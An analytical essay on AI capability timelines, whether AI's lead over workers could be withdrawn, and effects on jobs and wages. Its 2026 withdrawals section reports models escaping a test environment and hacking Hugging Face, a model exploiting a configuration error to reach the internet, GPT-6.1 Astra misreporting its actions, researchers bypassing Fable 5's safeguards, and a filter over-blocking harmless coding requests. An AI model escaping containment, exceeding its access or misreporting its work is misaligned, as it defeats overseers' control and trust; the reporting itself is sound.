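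OpenAI's records are a partial test. Between March and October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rose on both groups of tasks together, as it would in a gradual rise, but it rose quickly. At 23%, agents had 0.3 successes for every failure, and at 46% they had 0.85. If that ratio keeps growing at the same rate, success will reach 80% around August 2027 on the shorter tasks and around September on the longer ones. The rise from 23% to 80% on the shorter tasks would take about 17 months, which is close to the length of METR's surge.

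The date also depends on the threshold. On the same trend, agents would not reach 95% on either group until the middle of 2028. Requiring better work would also delay the date, because fewer attempts would pass. The trend shows that a gradual rise can still be fast, but it is extrapolated from only two months' figures on research at an AI company, where agents may improve faster than they do in other offices.

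### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

All these methods assume that the past is a good guide to the future. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, thinks this is true for tasks that AI already does to some extent, but not for tasks that it can't do or does very badly. He gives examples of experts who expected future AI to be a better version of the AI they had. In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne argued that computers would do best at tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules. Later, people described AI as a technology for making predictions. Neither view gave much reason to expect systems that write essays and programs.

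Erdil has the same objection to Acemoglu's estimate that companies will automate only about 5% of tasks. He considers the estimate reasonable for a technology that is just a better language model. But it assumes that AI won't learn to do many new kinds of task within ten years, and Erdil thinks AI will.

He suggests starting from the human brain, which shows that a physical system of limited size can do the work. He estimates that matching it would take about 10^15 calculations per second, 10^24 calculations for training (roughly what a brain performs by age 30), and as much data as a person encounters in that time. AI companies already have all three for most tasks, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's.

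Erdil estimates when AI companies will find a good enough learning method by comparing the computing power people have used on AI so far, probably between 10^26 and 10^30 calculations, with the most that evolution could have used to produce the brain, 10^45. He treats each power of ten in between as equally likely to be the amount needed. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, companies will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives them up to a 20% chance of finding the method by then. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher because companies can also make up for a worse learning method with more computing power.

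This calculation gives a probability rather than a date, and much of it depends on how little we know about the search. The 10^45 figure is a physical limit and could be far more than anyone needs. It is also for matching the brain at every cognitive task, which is much harder than outperforming the typical worker at most computer-based work.

Erdil's argument is more useful for predicting the order in which AI will master different tasks. He expects AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has plenty of data and evolution hasn't made people very efficient. Scientific reasoning should therefore come before perception and movement. This fits the results of the freelance projects, in which agents could write a competent description of a bathroom but couldn't build a decent 3D model of it.

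He also warns against extending a straight line through test scores, and the Remote Labor Index shows why. The best automation rate on the index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it will reach 80% in February 2030. If instead the ratio of successes to failures keeps growing by the same percentage each month, the automation rate will reach 80% in September 2027. Nine months of data can't show which projection is right, and larger budgets account for some of the rise.

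### When AI speeds up AI research

The dates in the table assume that every doubling takes equally long. If AI helps researchers build better AI, each doubling could be faster than the one before, a trend forecasters call superexponential. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. AI would then reach a month-long task in 18 months instead of 23, or by November 2027. Even an infinite number of these doublings would take only 40 months, so the horizon would exceed any length by September 2029. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, AI would not reach a month-long task until October 2028.

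The AI Futures Project has built the best-known models of this kind. It also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in early 2025 in which AI takes over its own development. The main milestone in its model is the "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally used METR's horizons to estimate how much computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, such an AI would need.

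Nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any would. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had lowered the 80% horizon he required from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. He had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

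By August the group preferred to extrapolate "uplift", which is how many times as fast software engineers work with AI. The model doubles the part of this multiple above one, so going from 1.5 to 2 is one doubling and from 2 to 3 is another. This avoids choosing a horizon, but it relies on engineers' estimates of their own speed.

An Automated Coder could still be bad at most office work, because it wouldn't need to calm an angry client, chase a missing bank statement or take legal responsibility for a set of accounts. Programming is also unusually easy for AI to practise, since a computer can run the code and test whether it works. The milestone matters for other computer-based work mainly because it might speed up AI research, which might then produce AI that can do everything else.

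The group's November forecast does cover office work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work. The group also thinks AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027. Both forecasts assume that companies don't deliberately slow down. If the group is right, AI will outperform the typical worker even earlier.

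Their main reason is a METR investigation of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's AI improving about twice as fast in October as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. The forecasters calculate from this that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model.

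They then tried several simple extrapolations, most of which give dates for the AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic or METR's findings about Anthropic. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence for the 80% figure from the public version. METR warns that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Naam cites two economists who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thinks the group is moving in the right direction but puts the chance of the AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

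The group's record so far is mixed. *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (Observer, 2026) reports that in February the group graded its *AI 2027* scenario and found that AI had progressed at about two-thirds of the predicted speed. At that pace, something expected in two years would take three. Observer credits the group with foreseeing that agents would become much better at coding and research while remaining disappointing as consumer products.

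Lifland and colleagues have also moved their dates in both directions. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that their December 2025 model predicted the automated coder in May 2031, about four years later than the original scenario. In November 2026, they calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of that scenario. Naam compares the scenario with the tasks AI completes inside companies and says it overestimates their length more than 100-fold. These assessments could all be accurate, because they measure different things. Still, the December model was only about a year old when the November forecast was made, which matters in deciding how much to trust that forecast.

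### Which assumption moves the date most

The next table starts from the April 2028 date and changes one assumption at a time. Unless noted, it uses METR's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, a target of 167 hours and four-month doublings.

| Assumption changed | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings take 89 days | October 2027 | 6 months earlier |
| Doublings take seven months | September 2029 | 17 months later |
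| 50% success is enough | June 2027 | 10 months earlier |
| 95% success is necessary | February 2029 | 11 months later |
| The target is a 40-hour task | July 2027 | 8 months earlier |
| The target is a 2,000-hour task | June 2029 | 14 months later |
| METR's horizons are wrong by a factor of 2.3 | November 2027 or September 2028 | 5 months either way |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | November 2027 | 5 months earlier |
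| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | October 2028 | 6 months later |
| The human worker already knows the project | January to August 2029 | 9 to 17 months later |
| The starting point is 16 minutes in October 2026, as on OpenAI's own tasks | November 2029 | 19 months later |

The 95% row assumes that METR's curve still fits at such high success rates, which Kwa and colleagues had too little data to check.

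Replacing METR's tasks with real ones moves the date more than any other single change. The doubling time has the widest range, with 23 months between the dates given by the fastest and slowest trends, and it also multiplies the effect of the other assumptions. Starting from 16 minutes delays the date by 19 months if doublings take four months, but by about two and a half years if they take seven. With a 16-minute start and seven-month doublings, AI wouldn't reach a month-long task until March 2032.

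## Could AI's lead over people be lost or withdrawn?

Once AI does a kind of work better than people, people are unlikely to catch up, but governments and AI companies can still stop others from using it. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to cut off its most capable public model for 19 days.

People who call the change irreversible could mean any of three things. Suppose AI overtakes the bookkeeper in the earlier example. The technical claim is that no bookkeeper will ever again outperform the best AI. The economic claim is that firms wouldn't go back to hiring bookkeepers even if their reason for replacing them disappeared, perhaps because too few people still had the skills. The political claim is that people who wanted to reverse the change would no longer have the power to do it. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a country could still choose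 to employ bookkeepers even if they had fallen permanently behind AI.

### The boiling-water analogy

In *The Thousand-Day Window*, Mostaque compares the change to water coming to the boil. Someone can turn down the heat before it boils, but afterwards, he writes, "the water will become steam, no matter what you do."

Real water doesn't behave like this. Boiling a pot dry takes nearly seven times as much heat as bringing the water to the boil from room temperature, so a cook who turns off the stove when it boils keeps almost all the water. Escaped steam turns back into water on any cold surface.

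The analogy illustrates a threshold, where steady heating changes little for a long time and then a lot at once. AI could have a threshold too, since its success rate on METR's tasks can rise steeply within a couple of years. But a threshold doesn't prevent a return to the earlier state. Mostaque's argument also needs hysteresis, which means that a system doesn't return to its earlier state when the cause of the change goes away. For example, a steel needle inside a coil of wire becomes a magnet when someone switches on the current, and it stays a magnet when they switch the current off. Heating the needle can still demagnetize it, so hysteresis only makes a change harder to reverse, and someone has to show separately that it is present.

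A company creates AI's abilities by training a model, and the finished model keeps working after training stops. If every company halted its research tomorrow, AI would still be as capable as it is today. People could therefore regain the lead only if they became much better at the work, or if the existing models got worse at it or disappeared.

### Chess and Go

People have had almost 30 years to catch up with computers at chess and have not done so. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in 2006 a later champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost to a program running on an ordinary computer. No leading player has beaten a top program in a match on equal terms since then. Players have improved by studying with the programs, but the programs have improved faster. Go professionals also have not regained the lead since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

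For years after Kasparov's defeat, a person with a program could beat the program alone. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at judging which program to trust in which position. By the late 2010s, the best programs were so strong that a person who overruled them was more likely to choose a worse move than a better one.

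The bookkeeper who corrects an AI's reconciliations is in a similar position to those amateurs. In chess, that position lasted more than a decade, several times as long as Mostaque's thousand days. It may not last as long in other fields. Go programs, for example, took less than two years to go from their first win over a professional without a handicap to beating the top-ranked player.

Even a program that beats every professional can have a weakness that people can exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against one of the strongest Go programs. Researchers had trained a second program to look for flaws in it, and this revealed that the Go program often failed to detect an opponent slowly encircling a large group of its stones. Pelrine learned the tactic and used it without a computer's help, though he wasn't the better player in general. Firms also face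 opponents, such as fraudsters who send fake invoices. An AI that is better than the bookkeeper on average could still cost the firm more if fraudsters knew about a single weakness.

Chess also has fixed rules and an undisputed winner. A program can learn by playing millions of games against itself, but it can't learn in this way whether a client will like a redesigned bathroom. AI may therefore take longer to gain a lead in work like this. It could also lose that lead through neglect. A chess program from 2006 plays as well as it ever did, but if 5% of bookkeeping rules change each year, about 40% of the rules used by an AI that nobody updates will be out of date after ten years (1 minus 0.95^10). An AI that looks up the current rules would avoid most of this problem, as long as someone kept it running.

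Chess programs now outplay professional players, who still make a living from the game. Organisers ban programs from tournaments and lose little by it, because audiences want to watch the best humans play and still pay to do so. A firm that only wants its accounts reconciled has no such reason to prefer a person.

### Could people lose the ability to make AI?

Countries sometimes lose the knowledge needed to make things. In the 2000s, the United States spent years relearning how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the original staff had left. AI would be much harder to lose this way. Researchers have published many of the methods, and training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who has it can copy exactly. For example, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion weights.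 At half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Rebuilding AI from scratch is also starting to take less computing power. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142 in February 2025. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 eleven months later, and Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used less than a fifth as much computing power to train it. These estimates are rough, and companies can train a model partly on the answers of another model that took more computing power to train. Without such models to learn from, training the newer ones might take more computing power.

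Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The true lag may be longer, because the average gap was eight index points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking skills in October. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

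Recent open-weight models do seem to be useful, although test scores can exaggerate how useful a model is. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody used the early open-weight model DeepSeek R1 for valuable work, but they consider this summer's GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic a lot of money.

If open-weight models stay this close to the leading ones, within about a year of AI overtaking the typical worker, anyone could download a model that outperforms that worker. No company or government could then recall every copy. Developers already can't recall open-weight models that are used for hacking. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

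Developers may stop publishing weights, though. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without them, and that China's draft export rules could restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) describes a policy DeepSeek published in early December on when it would withhold weights. DeepSeek would rate each model on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. If a model matched the world's leading models in any of these areas, DeepSeek would publish its weights only after documenting an ample safety margin. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reported the policy, but DeepSeek had removed it from its website by 4 December, so it is unclear whether the policy still applies.

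None of these four areas is office work. But a model's weights come as a single file, so withholding a model because it is good at hacking also withholds its ability to do bookkeeping. Developers can sometimes weaken the hacking ability and keep the rest. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, according to Ding and Anderson. If that works reliably, safety rules might do little to limit access to AI that is good at office work.

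Whether AI's lead could be withdrawn depends largely on when developers stop publishing model weights, if they do. No model, published or not, yet outperforms the typical worker on whole projects. If developers stopped publishing weights now, the first models to pass that point would exist only on the servers of a few companies, and governments could order those companies to switch them off. If developers stopped a year or so after that point, copies of such models would already be public, and governments could not switch them all off. This timing is approximate, because thieves could steal a closed model's weights, and users can get more out of a published model by giving it better tools.

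### Chips, electricity and suppliers

Running a model is much harder than copying it. Someone with Kimi K2.5 on a portable drive still needs a server with several data-centre chips to run it at a useful speed, and a service for millions of users needs whole data centres and the electricity to power them. The supply of chips depends on very few companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of those chips.

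Existing chips can run for years, so cutting off this supply would not stop AI immediately. It would make AI more expensive and limit how many people could use it, but AI's abilities would not change. The firm in the earlier example might go back to its bookkeeper because it couldn't get enough computing time, even though the AI was still better at the job.

A government that wanted AI out of most offices could ban businesses from using it for certain work, without having to find every copy. Large firms obey many laws that they could profitably break, because auditors, insurers or angry employees might expose them. Some firms would cheat, since an account reconciliation done by AI can look just like one done by a person, but the ban could still work tolerably well, as the ban on computer help in chess tournaments does despite some cheating.

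### Technologies that people have given up

People have abandoned technologies that they still knew how to build. Air France and British Airways retired Concorde in 2003 because its flights no longer made enough money, and no airline has carried passengers faster than sound since. People could also abandon AI if it cost more than it was worth, but the price of a given level of ability has been falling.

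Bans can work too. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out about 99% of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Relatively few companies made those chemicals, which is also true of the most capable AI. But manufacturers found affordable substitutes, whereas the substitute for AI is a person, who may cost far more. At the prices in the earlier example, a ban would cost the firm $59 per reconciliation, and more if AI extended its lead by getting better or cheaper.

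Countries could also secretly break an agreement to stop using AI. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, then secretly ran the largest such programme in history. A country that promised to give up office AI could hide its continued use more easily than it could hide a chemical factory. Training a new leading model is harder to hide because it takes huge data centres, so an agreement to stop improving AI would probably be easier to check than an agreement to stop using it.

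Scientists have also paused work and later resumed it. In 1974, biologists agreed to suspend some gene-splicing experiments, which they resumed the next year under safety rules. Most of what AI companies did in 2026 was closer to a temporary pause like this than to a ban.

### Withdrawals and pauses in 2026

| Event | What stopped | For how long | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 | All public access | 19 days | Withdrew an existing capability |
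| OpenAI's summer pause | Some training | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs | Delayed new capabilities |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Delayed new capabilities, and withdrew existing ones from its own researchers |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned release | No new date given | Kept a finished model from the public |
| Anthropic's training delay | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Delayed new capabilities |

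Only the suspension of Fable 5 took a released model away from the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company released it on 9 June and the government imposed export controls three days later, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026) reports that the order covered only foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. But Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out. It restored access on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.

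The suspension shows how quickly a government can withdraw a closed model, even on disputed evidence. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. But few firms could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told customers of AI Gateway, which resells access to AI models, that they could still use Anthropic's other models. Claude Opus 4.8, one of those models, completes about half as many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects as Fable 5 does.

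When Fable 5 came back, it had a stricter filter that blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming and sent them to Opus 4.8. So Fable 5 remained unavailable for a small part of computer-based work after the suspension ended.

OpenAI's pauses mostly affected models that weren't yet available. The first came after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that some of the largest training runs were still on hold after the two weeks, but work on products for customers continued. OpenAI says its stricter security requirements have been very costly and have delayed its research.

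OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training and internal use of its leading models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and fixed the weaknesses they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one was a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. OpenAI thus relied on AI to help make its training safe to resume, which suggests that a company may find it hard to give up its own models for long.

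OpenAI finished GPT-6.1 Astra but decided not to release it. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* that the model didn't meet the company's safety standards. In some tests it failed to report accurately what it had done, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. The public still had its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so for users the cancellation meant a delay of weeks.

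Anthropic's delay was voluntary and didn't follow an incident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop future ones.

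Outsiders can't easily verify this kind of pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training begins, and that the company released Fable 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. But even if every leading company stopped for the same six weeks, the central estimate for when AI can do month-long software tasks would move only from April to May 2028.

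## What is expected to happen to jobs, wages and output?

Most economists expect AI to change the economy gradually, even if it outperforms the typical worker at most computer-based work by 2030. Others calculate that automating this work could double the US economy or multiply it by more than ten. Wages could rise or collapse, depending mainly on how much work machines still can't do. So far the United States has had no general loss of jobs, but employers have hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI.

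### How the remaining work limits growth

Suppose a renovation firm has 100 employees. Thirty-four draw plans, prepare quotes and send invoices, and the other 66 build bathrooms. An AI then takes over all the screen work at almost no cost. If the 34 office workers leave, the firm completes no more bathrooms than before, because its builders were already busy. If half of them retrain as builders, the firm has 83 builders and completes 26% more bathrooms (83/66). If all of them retrain, it completes 52% more. An AI that drew plans a thousand times as fast would not raise that figure, because the number of builders would still limit how many bathrooms the firm could complete.

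Epoch AI applies similar reasoning to the whole US economy but lets one kind of work partly replace the other. For example, better plans might save builders some of the hours they spend fixing mistakes. The model is a standard one in economics:

Y = A × [αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is output, *R* is the amount of remote work, *N* is the amount of in-person work and *A* is the general level of technology. α is the weight of remote work. Epoch AI sets it at 34%, its estimate of the share of tasks that people can do remotely. ρ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

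At the renovation firm σ is zero, because every bathroom needs plans and building work in fixed proportions. If σ is below 1, in-person work caps output however much remote work AI does, but there is no cap if σ is 1 or above. Epoch AI gives a historical example of each case. Farming became far more productive, but people can eat only so much, and farming is now 1–2% of the US economy. When machines made cloth cheaper in Britain, people bought so much more of it that textiles became a larger part of the economy.

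Epoch AI assumes that AI multiplies the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000, and that half the people it displaces move into in-person jobs. The table applies the formula to a hundredfold increase. The last two columns also assume that employers pay each in-person worker what one more would add to output.

| Elasticity (σ) | Total output | Pay for in-person work | In-person workers' share of output |
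|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 times today's | 2.3 times today's | 99% |
| 1 | 5.6 times | 4.4 times | 66% |
| 4 | 26 times | 2.1 times | 7% |
| 10 | 31 times | 1.4 times | 4% |

Epoch AI uses an elasticity of 0.5 in its pessimistic case and 10 in its optimistic one. It describes the results as ranging from a doubling of the economy to more than tenfold growth. Over a decade, that would mean growth of at least 7% a year in the pessimistic case and 25% in the optimistic one. Most of the difference depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 1. Raising it from 4 to 10 has little effect on output.

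The evidence for a high elasticity is weak. Epoch AI relies partly on the pandemic, when about a third of US workers switched to working from home and output fell by only about 9%. Fitting the model to data from that period gives an elasticity of 12.9, though Epoch AI warns that this figure isn't robust. Most of those people were doing their old tasks from home, which suggests that many tasks don't need an office but doesn't show that more computer work can make up for a shortage of builders or nurses. Epoch AI accepts that this reading is possible but argues that its conclusion would still hold, because AI could then do a larger share of all work. Even with a larger share, though, output would have a limit. If remote work's weight were 46%, the share of wages that Dingel and Neiman attribute to jobs people can do from home, output at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise to only about 2.6 times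 today's.

Epoch AI also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers can replace each other. Most were between 1 and 3, and the true figure may be closer to 4 because researchers are less likely to publish high estimates. However, those studies measured fairly small changes in the mix of workers, and employers might find it much harder to use a hundredfold increase in one kind of work. The pessimistic 0.5 comes from studies of food and other goods, which replace each other poorly because they meet different needs.

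Even the pessimistic case needs a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that running ten billion digital workers continuously would take the equivalent of 250 million Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. It thinks chip production could support this in the early 2030s. AI could therefore overtake the typical worker some years before there are enough digital workers to produce these gains.

The table also shows that faster growth doesn't necessarily mean higher pay. In-person workers earn more in every row because plentiful AI makes their work more valuable, but this gain depends on the model's assumption that AI can't do their jobs. At an elasticity of 10, their pay rises by 40% while output rises 31-fold, and nearly all the new income goes to the owners of AI.

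### Why wages might rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh drop that assumption. They divide all work, including physical work, into small tasks and suppose that machines become able to do the simple ones first and then increasingly complex ones. In their model, wages depend on how fast automation pushes people into fewer kinds of task, compared with how fast investment in machines and buildings makes the remaining tasks more valuable.

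Suppose 100 people are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, and machines take over five of the tasks. Each remaining task now has 20 people instead of ten. If companies have built enough machines to double the output of the automated tasks, they can use twice as much of the other work, and wages hold up. But if companies automate nine tasks before they have built many machines, all 100 people crowd into the last task. It then has ten times as many people as before, and most of what the extra people produce is worth very little.

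Wages collapse before machines can do every task, but they fall only to about what a machine costs. Once there are more people than the remaining tasks need, some have to compete with machines at tasks that machines can already do, and employers will pay them no more than the machine costs. Since these people could replace other workers, everyone's wage falls to about that level.

Korinek and Suh calculate how wages and output would change at different speeds of automation. If machines take over about 1% of tasks a year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise indefinitely. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse, while growth eventually settles at 18% a year, enough to double the economy about every four years. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, automation is rapid at first and then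 slows down, and wages collapse but recover once investment catches up. Korinek points out in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages can therefore fall even if machines are never able to do every task.

The worst of these scenarios requires capable robots as well as capable software. If AI learned to do all computer-based work but then made little progress on other work, the fourth scenario would fit best. Office workers would move into in-person jobs, lowering pay there until investment created enough demand for that work.

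### Employed but badly paid

People could still have jobs even if AI were better than them at everything. The usual argument relies on comparative advantage, which economists use to explain why a rich country buys goods it could make more efficiently itself. AI runs on a limited number of chips, and a chip doing one task can't do another at the same time, so companies would use AI where its advantage over people was most valuable and leave the rest of the work to people.

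This argument doesn't guarantee good pay. Suppose an hour of computing time can produce either 60 account reconciliations or research worth $600. Each reconciliation that the AI does then costs $10 in lost research. The bookkeeper in the earlier example takes two hours over a reconciliation, so a firm would pay her up to $5 an hour, even though the AI is much faster. Now suppose companies build so many more chips that an extra hour of computing time earns only $60. A reconciliation by AI costs $1, and the most she can earn is 50 cents an hour. In general:

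highest hourly wage = cost of having AI produce one unit × units the person produces per hour

Comparative advantage keeps people employed as long as AI's capacity is limited and people can accept whatever wage results. It keeps them well paid only if AI's capacity is so scarce that using AI for their work costs more than a good human wage. If AI could do a bookkeeper's work for a small fraction of the minimum wage, she couldn't live on what a firm would be willing to pay her, and minimum-wage laws would prevent the firm from hiring her at all. Similarly, tractors had only a small advantage over farm horses at some jobs, but a horse's work no longer covered the cost of its feed.

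The limit on wages doesn't apply to work that AI can't do at any price, or to work that customers want a person to do, such as professional chess. It is hard to estimate how many people could make a living from such work, because that depends on what everyone else could afford to buy.

### Losing the simple tasks or the expert ones

As long as AI can do only part of a job, its effect on pay depends on which part. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two groups whose routine work seemed equally likely to disappear when computers arrived. Over about 40 years, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% and their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% and their numbers rose by 175%.

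Autor and Thompson propose that the two jobs' wages moved in opposite directions because software took the simple tasks from accounting clerks and the expert tasks from inventory clerks. Accounting software took over filing and arithmetic, leaving clerks with difficult reconciliations and other problems. Fewer people could do that work, so wages rose. Inventory systems took over tracking and pricing, leaving clerks to count and stack. Almost anyone could do that, so more people competed for the jobs and wages fell.

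Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise a task required by how specialised the words in its description were. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation (a large change compared with most other occupations), its wages rose by 18%. This is a correlation from a period when computers needed explicit instructions, so it may not hold for AI, which can learn a task from examples.

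A better AI could therefore either raise or lower the bookkeeper's pay. If it matches the easy transactions and leaves her the disputed ones, she becomes more of a specialist. If it resolves the disputes and leaves her to phone clients for missing bank statements, her firm could hire someone without her training. The same AI can also affect two people in one occupation differently. Autor and Thompson expect senior software engineers to gain, because writing routine code is a minor part of their work. They expect junior engineers' pay to fall, because routine coding is their main skill, though the number of junior jobs might rise.

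Autor and Thompson also think people underestimate how much new work will appear. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that didn't exist in 1940. But the new jobs usually go to different people from those who lost the old ones, and workers can wait a long time to benefit. In the Industrial Revolution, working-class living standards took about five decades to start rising. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but are less sure about 2040 and 2050. They think AI could eventually do both expert and simple tasks better and more cheaply than people, in which case the distinction between those tasks would no longer help anyone.

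### What economists forecast

The most detailed forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents said what they expected in general, and what they would expect if AI progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly by 2030.

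In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, customer service agent, paralegal and clerical worker, and robots can work in any home or factory. AI must also be as cheap and reliable as people are now. It would therefore be much better than the typical worker at most computer-based work. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%.

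The economists' growth forecasts are much less dramatic than the theories above. Their median forecast is 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, compared with about 2.4% recently. In the rapid scenario, it is 3.3% in the late 2020s and 3.5% in the late 2040s, which would make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than they otherwise expect.

That is close to the 26% in the renovation example, where half the office workers retrain and screen work cannot replace a builder's work. It is far below even Epoch AI's pessimistic case, in which output rises by about 90%. The comparison is rough, because the economists' ordinary forecast already includes some benefit from AI. But they evidently think that, 20 years after AI became this capable, the economy would have achieved only a small part of the potential gain. Their most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly. They also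 mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

The survey measured jobs by the labour force participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median economist expects 61% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050, mostly because the population is ageing. In the rapid scenario, the rate falls to about 59% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The economists also expect 6% of the labour force to be unemployed in this scenario, so about 52% of adults would have a job in 2050, compared with 60% in 2025.

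Perhaps most surprisingly, the median economist expects office work (business and analytical jobs) to make up about 20% of the US labour force in 2050 even in the rapid scenario, compared with 20.4% in 2025. The AI experts expect 18% and the superforecasters 16%. Either the economists think employers will keep using people for work that AI does better, or they expect office workers to move to new tasks that still count as office work.

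These medians are very uncertain. The economists' 80% range for participation in 2050 in the rapid scenario runs from 45.5% to 61%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. The lower end would mean tens of millions of people leaving the labour force. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

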